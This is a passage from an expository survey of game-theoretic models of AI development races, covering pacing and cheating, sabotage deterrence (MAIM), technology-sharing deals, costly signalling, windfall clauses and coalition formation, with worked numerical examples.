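Suppose a firm starts racing in secret while its rival keeps pacing. The rival sees the first evidence at time L and starts racing, but its faster progress won't reach the market until 2L. The cheating firm therefore has an advantage in the market for L units of time, and by the end it has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps.

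To find out whether cheating pays, suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 and the other numbers are as before. (The profits before time L are the same either way, so they can be left out.)

- While the rival's products show only its slower pace, the cheat's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5. After subtracting 3 for discounting and 0.9 for the hazard, their present value shrinks at a rate of 2.4.
- Once the rival's faster progress reaches the market, the cheat's profits grow at only α − β = 1, so their present value shrinks at a rate of 2.9.

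Adding the two periods together, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an open race. Its value rises to 0.395 when L is 0.5 and 0.410 when L is 1. Pacing is worth 0.4, and cheating reaches that value when L is about 0.61. With any longer lag, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would prefer pacing to a race but can't sustain it.

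The model's unit of time has no fixed length, so the longest workable lag, 0.61 units, could be months or years. With α = 2, a firm that races for one unit multiplies its profits by about 7.4 if its rival stands still. If that increase takes a year, the longest workable lag is about seven months, and if it takes five years, the lag is about three years.

The same calculation for other hazards gives the table below.

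| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Below 0.5 the firms don't want to pace, and more openness won't change that. At 1 or above, a firm would lose by breaking away even if its rival never noticed. Openness is useful between these values, especially near 0.5, where even a short lag undermines pacing.

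More rivalry still helps at a hazard of 0.9, where the longest lag rises from 0.40 when β is 0.5 to 0.68 when β is 1.5. A larger β makes being cheated more damaging, but it also makes the race that follows worse for the cheater.

### What outside evaluators would change

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress. It might do so by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that tracks its research from inside. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as an example of such an evaluator. Some developers have pledged to admit embedded evaluators.

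Suppose firms release models one unit of time after developing them, and the hazard is 0.9. Cheating is then worth 0.410 and pacing 0.4, so pacing fails. If evaluators took only 0.3 units to tell each firm what the other had built, a cheat's head start in the market would shrink to 0.3, and cheating would be worth 0.382. The firms could then pace without anyone having the power to punish them, as long as the evaluators reported honestly and quickly.

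The information also has to reach the rival, so an evaluator that reported only to the firm's own board wouldn't shorten the lag. If only one firm admits evaluators, its rival can stop worrying about it, but that firm still can't see what the rival is doing.

Evaluators would not eliminate the racing equilibrium either. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the model with a lag, it is an equilibrium for two level firms to race, however long the lag, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. The firms still need some reason to expect each other to pace, including confidence that the rival is rational, which the next section discusses.

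The assumption that only released models are dangerous is also doubtful. If a model could cause a disaster while its developer was still using it internally, a developer that cheated would risk its own profits from the start, which would make cheating less tempting. But its rival would be in danger before it could notice the cheating. Evaluators would then be useful for warning rivals as well as for keeping firms honest.

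### Sabotage as punishment

A firm that responds to racing by racing also increases the danger to itself. A state can instead sabotage its rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

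The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally broader hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this kind of deterrence may be the default, since states could fear both a rival's strategic advantage and a rival's loss of control. The threat alone might lead countries to police their own projects, in which case no sabotage would be needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a further advantage in deterrence because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up, as a race would.

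The larger the prize, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter a state from racing. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a state that races alone gets 5 if its project survives and 1 if its rival wrecks it. If sabotage succeeds with probability d, racing alone is worth 5 − 4d on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual pacing only if d is above one half. If a surviving project is worth 20 instead, sabotage has to succeed more than 89% of the time. The argument for MAIM assumes an enormous prize, since it starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination, according to Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. That belief gives a state a motive for sabotage, but it also makes the state's rival harder to deter.

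Several critics doubt that sabotage could be reliable enough. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that doesn't speak for the institute as a whole, argues that most attacks would delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and could return to a version saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware may also be spread over many sites and operators. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China can carry out the basic threat without nuclear weapons.

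If sabotage only delays a project, a state would have to threaten something worse to deter a determined rival, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. The MIRI essay calls this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. Punishment carries more risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a similar change over time. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

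### Where to draw the line

A state relying on sabotage also has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it needs to know which activity should trigger a response. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, can notice a breach somewhat late and still race and leave the cheater worse off.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, according to the MIRI essay. He expects thousands of automated researchers would need months to reach superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt the work. The essay replies that the process might be much faster, and that this line leaves almost no margin for error. Automation also increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less.

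AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state needs to see a breach before it can credibly threaten to respond to one. A state could instead threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be a form of blackmail and could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

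AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that the tensions come from the attempt to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. On this view, powerful states will be tempted to sabotage each other, and the question is whether they can turn that temptation into a more stable arrangement. This reasonably answers critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it doesn't show that the threat would work.

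The MIRI essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to see and to attack than a change in how researchers use a model, but states would also give up or delay some benefits of advanced AI.

### When players carry out the sabotage

In MAIM, sabotage works best as a threat that nobody has to carry out, but in Root's one-shot model the United States and China sabotage each other. The strategy exercises described in the MIRI essay came out closer to Root's result. Teams playing the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. This is weak evidence because it comes from a small number of games.

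Root also finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, whereas under the folk theorem it can support cooperation. This may be because his models include pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough could bring. The threat of future punishment does little to deter a player who can eliminate its rival first.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, for example, pacing forever is worth 30, while breaking away is worth only 14 if the rival retaliates in every later round. Now suppose that breaking away gives a player a probability w of winning outright before the rival can respond, and that winning is worth 5 in every later round. Breaking away is then worth 14 + 36w, which exceeds 30 if w is above about 44%. Patience no longer does much to sustain pacing, because a patient player also values a permanent victory more.

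In Root's models, accumulating risks could lead rivals to cooperate. These risks include misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous technology. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can sustain pacing only when the common danger is large enough. But a stable balance of sabotage might not remove the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that such a balance would require both sides to have enough visibility and enough ability to do damage, and that even then, states might build AI that escaped their control.

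### Paying a laggard in technology

A leader can also make restraint worthwhile for a rival by offering it something in return. Cash may not work without enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) proposes sharing technology instead. The laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of research, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

To see why cash fails, suppose that a laggard can expect 8 in total over two years by racing now. The leader offers it 5 each year to stay out. After a year out, the laggard has fallen so far behind that it could get only 2 by racing, so the leader has no reason to pay it more than 2. The laggard foresees this, so it expects only 7 from the deal, 5 in the first year and 2 in the second, and refuses. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

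Now suppose the leader gives the laggard discoveries worth 5 in the first year, and these keep the laggard close enough to get 5 by racing in the second. The leader then has to keep sharing to stop it from racing. The laggard can expect 10 in total, so it accepts. It can still punish a broken promise by racing, an ability it would have lost by accepting cash.

In Stafford and Trager's model, research succeeds at random, knowledge accumulates, and new technologies can cause accidents that hurt both sides. The first side to reach a milestone called transformative AI gains at the other's expense. Sharing technology lets both sides learn as fast as they would separately, but at lower cost, because they don't duplicate each other's work. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it needn't repeat the leader's mistakes.

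Whether they can make such a deal depends on the gap between them. When small, near-term advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind not to compete. When those advances are more valuable and there is also a lot to gain from reaching the milestone first, the laggard must also be close enough to force the leader to bargain, so the gap can be neither too large nor too small. In Roussel and colleagues' one-shot model, by contrast, a mutual pause is easiest to sustain when the two sides are exactly level, but neither side in that model can offer the other anything.

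Stafford and Trager also show that these deals can work when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They add that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by not turning it into commercial products, and so loses profits by hiding it. This is a limited safeguard if the leader is willing to give up profits now to reach transformative AI first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also earn nothing from a hidden model until they release it, but cheating is still worthwhile if the lag is long enough.

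Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Emery-Xu and colleagues used to illustrate states so far behind that they don't try to catch up. Stafford and Trager emphasise that those states received help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was an important reason for Egypt and Ukraine to hold back, though they acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies has also limited the spread of weapons. Critics of the treaty argue that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

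The same objection may be stronger for AI. A deal of this kind needs discoveries that are useful but don't take the laggard much closer to the technology it has promised not to build. A power station is recognisably different from a bomb, but AI capabilities tend to advance together, as the MIRI essay points out. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research.

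## Trust and monitoring when stopping cannot be undone

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses can restart, and the threat of restarting helps deter its rival from cheating. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, is about firms that cannot restart. A company might be in this position if its researchers would leave for a competitor as soon as it stopped.

### How far two firms go

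In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The frontier is the technology of the firm that has gone further. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may arrive and end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they go on earning from what they have built. The danger therefore comes from advancing the frontier, not from using existing technology. The same would be true if reaching some unknown level of technology triggered the disaster.

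Suppose that firm i's profit is its share of a market,

(1 + tᵢ)/(2 + tᵢ + tⱼ),

where tᵢ and tⱼ are how far the two firms have gone, and that the hazard is 0.1 per unit of time. If the firms are level at t and one advances while the other stands still, its profit grows at the proportional rate

1/(1 + t) − 1/(2 + 2t) = 1/(2(1 + t)).

This rate is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at t = 1 and 0.1 at t = 4, where the gain from going further equals the risk of losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier never passes this point in any equilibrium. They describe it as the point where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profits from continuing, because its rival keeps up and its share stays at one half.

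There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. The firm's profit then grows at 1/(1 + t) − 1/(2 + t), which falls to 0.1 when t is about 1.7. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own progress is at least as valuable when its rival is more advanced. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had never left the starting line. The two firms can't both stop below the floor either, because each would gain by continuing alone.

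So the frontier ends up between about 1.7 and 4. In this example it always reaches 4, because the firm that stops first does better by stopping later. If it stopped at 1, its rival would go on to about 2.6, and if it stopped at 2, its rival would go on to about 3.2. Waiting leaves it with more technology and a smaller gap. (In some other versions of the model, where a small lead wins much more of the market, one firm stops early and the other stops later but still short of the ceiling.)

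At 4, each firm has half the market, as it would if neither had started, but reaching 4 has exposed them to a 33% risk of disaster.

Changing the hazard gives a surprising result.

| Hazard | Floor | Ceiling | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 49 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A safer technology leads to a higher total risk because the firms develop it so much further. But the disaster tends to come later, because reaching 49 takes more than twelve times as long as reaching 4.

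### Why the race ends at the ceiling

Past the ceiling, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too, as in a stag hunt. Unlike in a stag hunt, however, a mutual race is not an equilibrium here. This follows from backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back.

If one firm has stopped at 4, the other can gain less than 0.1 from each further unit of progress and would still face a hazard of 0.1, so it stops immediately. While both are still running, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop as well. Stopping therefore gives it half the market with no further danger. Going on can't give it more than it would get if its rival stayed at 4, and even that is worse than stopping, so both firms stop.

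This argument works only if a firm sees at once that its rival has stopped and each firm is sure that the other will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh relax these two assumptions in turn.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example uses profits of exp(αtᵢ − βtⱼ), as in their later paper, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a discount rate of 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1. The hazard is always greater than α, so the ceiling is at zero and the firms should stop immediately if they can do it together. For each unit of current profit, a firm's prospects are worth:

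- 10 if both stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

A firm that stops first gets between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival finds out. Until then, its own technology stands still, its rival takes more of its profits, and the danger continues. If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, stopping first is worth less than 1.18, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium. The firms may still stop together if each expects the other to, but this is not guaranteed.

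When a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average, news with a delay of fifteen units has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. A firm would still take the chance if the delay were any shorter, because a mutual stop is worth so much more than a mutual race. With these numbers, slow news alone is a fairly weak reason to race.

With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. If the average delay is 0.1, a firm gets 8.90 by stopping first, and 9.53 if its rival has already stopped and it continues until the news arrives. The firms may therefore wait for each other in a war of attrition. They don't wait long, because the advantage of being second is small and every moment of waiting is dangerous for both. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks to zero as the delay does. Their proof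 requires that a rival's progress keep hurting a firm however far the two have gone. That holds in this example but not in the market-share one, where each step takes less from the rival than the last.

### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

Now suppose that each firm is one of two types, in Harsanyi's sense. With probability p it is rational and has the payoffs above. Otherwise it is what Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy", and never stops. Trust here means p, the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

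Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out.

Stopping together is tempting to cheat on, because a firm can keep going and stop only when it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting costs something, because the firm prolongs a danger that would otherwise have ended. If the rival never stops, waiting saves the firm from having fallen behind for nothing. With an average delay of 2, the cost is 4.55 and the saving is 0.44, so a firm will stop on the agreed date only if

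4.55p ≥ 0.44(1 − p),

which means that p is at least 8.7%.

Stopping first requires more trust at this delay. Compared with racing forever, it gains 2.07 if the rival is rational and loses 0.44 if it isn't, so p has to be at least 17.4%. These two thresholds create three zones:

- With low trust (below 8.7%), every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
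- With high trust (above 17.4%), rational firms can still stop together, and a certain race to disaster is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms might race forever by each waiting for the other, but this becomes unlikely as trust rises. At p = 50%, the probability is at most 4.4%.

The thresholds are low because the hazard is so high that even a small chance of ending the race is valuable. If the hazard is 0.6 and the discount rate is 0.3, with everything else the same, the thresholds are 64% and 90%.

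### Why better monitoring can make things worse first

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also undermines stopping together, because each side loses less by waiting to check that the other has stopped.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
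| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| None | Impossible with any doubt | 4.7% |

Two rational firms that each put p at 8.3% can stop together immediately if news takes 4 units of time to arrive. If better monitoring cuts the delay to between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the probability of two such firms racing forever is at most 30%.

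The danger arises when monitoring improves only partially between firms that barely trust each other. At p = 50%, by contrast, stopping together remains possible until the delay falls below about 0.09, and faster news mostly helps.

The effect also depends on what monitoring reveals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that reliable monitoring stabilises a race if it confirms that a rival won't be able to deploy AGI for a long time, because the leader then has time to put safety first. That news is reassuring whatever the rival wants. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm waits for news of its rival's decision and can exploit good monitoring by letting the rival decide first.

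### Doubt about preferences

A rival that never stops may be rational. It might want to build the most advanced AI more than it wants to survive, or it might believe that the hazard is negligible. The model depends only on the rival's behaviour, so the same results hold whether a firm doubts its rival's rationality, preferences or beliefs about the danger.

Doubt about a rival can therefore lower payoffs as much as an actual change in preferences. Suppose that two firms are both rational and that the average delay is 2. If each is certain that the other is rational, they can stop immediately, and each expects a payoff of 10. If each thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, they race until disaster, and each firm's actual expected payoff is only 1.18. They would get the same payoff if both had come to prefer racing no matter what, even though here both are still rational.

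### How a player can reassure its rival

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can prove that it is willing to stop only by stopping, which is permanent. Players with more options could try something smaller first. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studies this using costly signals, which are actions that reveal a player's type because some types would be unwilling to take them. He finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

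For example, the careful developers described earlier have the stag hunt's payoffs (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), and the driven ones have the prisoner's dilemma's (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Suppose again that 60% of developers are careful, which is too few for two careful strangers to pace.

Suppose the main game follows a trial period whose payoffs are k times as large. Suppose also that careful developers pace in the trial and driven ones race, and that a careful developer paces in the main game only if both it and its rival paced in the trial.

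- For a careful developer, pacing in the trial costs an expected 0.2k compared with racing. It gains an expected 1.2 in the main game, because a careful rival will then pace with it.
- For a driven developer, pacing in the trial costs an expected 1.6k. It would gain an expected 2.4 in the main game by racing against careful rivals it had fooled.

The trial therefore separates the types if k is between 1.5 and 6. If k is smaller, driven developers pace in the trial and cheat afterwards, so a short or trivial pause doesn't show that a developer is careful. If k is larger, careful developers won't take the risk. Wasting money in public wouldn't separate the types if both valued a unit of payoff equally, because the driven developer gains twice as much from being trusted and would spend more.

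Reassurance also requires some initial trust. If only 40% of developers are careful, k must be at least 1.14 to deter driven developers but at most 1 for careful developers to accept the trial, so no trial of this kind works. A different gesture might work if it were even more burdensome for driven developers relative to careful ones.

Yoder and Haynes (2020, *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is better evidence for the mechanism than for how well it would work between governments, because governments have far more to lose and much less clearly defined options than the participants did.

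*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies signalling to AI. The state that leads in AI is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. Only an aggressive leader would use a decisive strategic advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. The rival can act before the leader gains that advantage. What the leader gets from exploiting the advantage depends on its type and on the signal it has sent. A useful signal of this kind would penalize later exploitation, since a restrained state loses nothing by accepting a penalty for something it never meant to do. But a state with a decisive advantage may be able to escape any penalty it has arranged for itself.

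### What permanence contributes

Permanent stopping helps end a race above the ceiling but has the opposite effect below it. Above the ceiling, a firm that stops can't restart, so its rival knows the stopped firm will never catch up and can safely stop too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can speed up again, racing can remain an equilibrium even when both firms would prefer to pace and each sees the other's speed immediately.

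Below the ceiling, the firms can't stop as early as they would like because stopping is permanent. In the market-share example, both would be better off if neither ever started. But a firm that stops at zero can't punish its rival for continuing, so the rival continues to 1.7. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so could support earlier stopping. Such threats could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

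A government may find it harder to reverse a rival's lead than to end its own pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that agree to hold back and can restart if they catch each other cheating. In its illustrative payoffs, which aren't based on data, each government gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it races alone and 1.0 if both race. A government that discovers cheating in time can restart, which leaves the cheat with 1.0. If it discovers the cheating too late to catch up, restarting achieves nothing, so the threat to restart no longer deters cheating.

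*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping ends the danger. This is doubtful for AI, because people can misuse or steal a system after its developer has stopped improving it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a hazard that stays at the highest level the firms have reached. Stopping no longer saves a firm from the existing danger, only from any increase, so it stops when its proportional gain falls to

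λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it rises as the frontier advances and r is the discount rate. If the hazard is constant, λ′ is zero and the firms in the market-share example never stop, however severe the danger is.

Extra background danger can then prolong the race. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows by about 22% with each unit of progress, and r is 0.1. The ceiling is 2.9. Adding a constant 0.5 to the hazard raises the ceiling to about 6, because firms that will probably lose everything anyway have less to protect. In the original model, where stopping ends the danger, the same addition would make both firms stop immediately.

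### More than two firms

The argument for the ceiling works with any number of firms. When one stops, the others see it, and each knows that if it stops too, the remaining firms will see that, and so on until the last one stops. In the market-share example, the ceiling with n firms is 10(n − 1)/n − 1, so it rises from 4 with two firms to 5.7 with three and 6.5 with four. The probability of disaster at the ceiling rises from 33% to 43% and 48%, because a firm in a more crowded market has more business to take from the others.

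Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard depends on how many firms are still advancing, the ceiling depends on the hazard that a single firm would create alone. If each of two firms contributes 0.05 to the total hazard of 0.1, a firm whose rival has stopped faces only half the danger and has more reason to continue, so the ceiling rises from 4 to 9. If both firms went that far, the probability of disaster would be 59%.

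The results on slow news and trust cover only two firms. More firms would probably make trust harder to sustain, since the danger remains if even one developer never stops. If a firm thinks each rival is 80% likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others, the chance it assigns to all of them being willing should be 64% with two rivals and 41% with four.

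## Sharing the gains and forming coalitions

A developer that can't trust its rival might still be willing to slow down if losing the race were less bad for it. A contract could achieve this by giving the loser part of the prize. Such a contract changes the developers' material payoffs but not their preferences. The contract has to be binding, because the winner would otherwise have little reason to share the prize.

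### Paying the loser

In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race with two teams, µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. The probability of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25.

Suppose both teams agree before the race that, if the AI works, the winner will give the loser a third of the prize. The loser then gets half as much as the winner instead of nothing, so the teams behave as if their enmity were 0.5. (Only the ratio matters, because shrinking both payoffs by the same factor doesn't change anyone's best choice.) The formula s = µ/(en) now gives 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, so both teams take every precaution and the probability of disaster falls to zero. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5, twice what it would be without the agreement.

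Smaller promises do much less. If the loser's share is t, each team's safety is

(1 − t)/(2(1 − 2t)),

up to a maximum of 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 44% if the loser gets a tenth and 33% if it gets a fifth. More teams need a more generous contract. With five teams, the winner would have to give 19% to each of the other four and keep only 24% for itself. A third is also not enough for two teams that know their capabilities. It cuts the risk from 67% to 56% if each team knows only its own, and to 42% if both know both.

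The calculation assumes that a team minds losing only because it misses the prize. That may be roughly true of two companies, but a government that expects its rival to dominate it would fear losing even if it received a third of the profits.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar contract for a different purpose. A firm that signs it promises to donate a large part of any profits so big that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The main aims are to protect people who might lose their jobs and to keep the wealth from going only to shareholders.

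The donation depends on the firm's profits as a share of world output. Under the proposal's preliminary schedule, a firm donates nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. In the proposal's example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, donates about $488 billion.

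The promise is cheap as long as such profits are unlikely. If a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that much every year from 2060, the clause would cost it about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At a 10% chance, the clause would cost $6.5 billion. Firms are therefore easiest to sign up before any of them looks likely to win.

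*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the one-shot race. The winner donates to good causes and pays the loser nothing, but this can still make losing less bad, because the loser may care about the same causes. Suppose both teams value a donated dollar half as much as a dollar they keep, and the winner donates two thirds of the prize. The winner values the third it keeps at 1/3 and the donation at another 1/3, for a total of 2/3, while the loser values the donation at 1/3. These are the same payoffs as when the winner paid the loser a third, so the risk again falls from 50% to zero.

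O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule would reduce the risk much less. In the $5 trillion example, the firm donates less than 10% of its profits, which would lower the risk in this race only to about 47%. A clause meant to spread wealth may therefore require donations too small to make firms much more careful.

Bova and colleagues find that firms will often accept a much stronger clause. In their main example, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 learn each other's capabilities only after signing, and µ is 2. Both gain by pledging the entire windfall if they value donated money at least 58% as much as their own profits. With five firms, 33% is enough. Firms expect less from a more dangerous race, so they give up less by signing.

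### Getting everyone to sign

A firm may not want to be the only one that signs. Take the contract that pays the loser a third, and suppose that only one of the two teams has signed it. Solving the race again, with µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, gives the following payoffs:

- If both sign, each expects 0.50.
- If one signs, it expects 0.23 and the other expects 0.40.
- If neither signs, each expects 0.25.

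This is a stag hunt. A team should sign if it thinks the other is at least 20% likely to sign, but two very suspicious teams could both refuse.

Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every team signs. A team that signs alone still expects 0.25, the same as if nobody had signed, so it loses nothing by signing. Teams therefore don't need to trust each other when they sign, though they must still trust the winner to pay.

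### Whether the winner would pay

After a race, the winner has what it wanted and the loser can no longer threaten it, so the winner may not keep a promise to share. If the teams think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will hand over the promised third, the loser expects a sixth of the prize, and the risk of disaster is 37.5% instead of zero.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could avoid paying through loopholes and clever accounting, or break the contract. They think careful drafting and monitoring could partly solve this. Bova and colleagues add that a firm with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The contract is therefore least reliable if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is also when losing is worst.

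A company might also object that its directors have no right to give so much away. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts judge a donation by what it was expected to cost when the company promised it. They compare the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them, but that doesn't make the original grant unreasonable.

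Even an honest firm may want to leave once it knows where it stands in the race. Bova and colleagues argue that this will seldom happen, but their formulas suggest otherwise. In their main example, suppose that the firms have pledged everything and value donations at 60% of profits, so the winner gets 0.6. Without the clause, the leader would get more than that whenever its lead was above 0.3, which happens in 72% of races. In 56% of races its lead is at least 0.5, so it would be completely safe anyway and could only lose by donating. A leader with a narrow lead has reason to stay, because without the clause it would have to cut corners. But leaders won't always want to stay, so the clause has to be legally binding.

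The loser also has to survive long enough to collect. A company that loses the race may go bankrupt, although its shareholders or creditors could still hold its claim. The companies could deal with this in advance by exchanging shares. If the owners of each company held a third of the other, the winner's owners would keep two thirds of the prize and the loser's owners would get one third, without the winner having to decide to pay. This wouldn't work between states, which have no shares. A defeated state might also lose its independence, so a state would probably want something it could hold before the race ended, such as shared control of the computers on which the AI ran.

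### What a coalition is worth

Developers could instead stop competing and build AI together. Cooperative game theory can be used to work out who would join and on what terms, starting with the value of each coalition, which is the total its members can secure by acting together.

The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by leaving. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a division that gives each player the average amount it adds to the group's value when players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. According to *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it is the only measure that satisfies a small set of fairness conditions, including that players in equivalent positions get the same share.

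The two can differ. Suppose company A has the best AI model, and companies B and C each have a data centre big enough to run it. A project is worth 1 if it includes A and at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise.

- The core gives everything to A. If B got any share at all, A and C could leave and divide that share between them.
- The Shapley value gives A 2/3, because A completes the project in four of the six possible orders. B and C get 1/6 each.

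The Shapley division rewards B and C for being useful, but it isn't stable, because A and B together get 5/6 and could get 1 by excluding C. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) suggests that the core, because it focuses on stability, may better reflect what each player could get in a market.

In this example, A and B get 1 together whatever C does. But in a race to build AI, a coalition's value depends on how outsiders behave, since a reckless outsider can win or cause a disaster. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a coalition's value as the most its members can get if outsiders do whatever is worst for them. That may be far too pessimistic, because outsiders have their own interests.

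### Three teams that could merge

Suppose there are three teams with µ = 1.5, an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities. A merged team draws a single capability, just as each separate team does. The formula s = µ/(en) gives the following results.

| Who merges | Probability of disaster | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.167 for each team |
| Two teams | 25% | 0.375 for the pair, 0.375 for the outsider |
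| All three | 0% | 1 to share |

If all three merge and share equally, each gets 0.333, twice what it would get alone. Whether a team would do better by leaving depends on how it expects the other two to respond:

- If they drop every precaution to hurt it, it can secure only 0.053. They would be guaranteeing themselves nothing, however, so this threat isn't credible.
- If they split up and race separately, it gets 0.167 and has no reason to leave.
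- If they stay together, it gets 0.375 and leaves.

When the others stay together, no other division works either, because each team would need at least 0.375, and the total of 1.125 is more than there is to share. The core is therefore empty. If the others would split up, the core contains many divisions, including equal thirds. The Shapley value also gives each team a third, since the three are interchangeable.

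The other two would probably stay together. Each gets 0.1875 in a pair and 0.167 alone, so splitting up to punish the third team would also hurt them, though only slightly.
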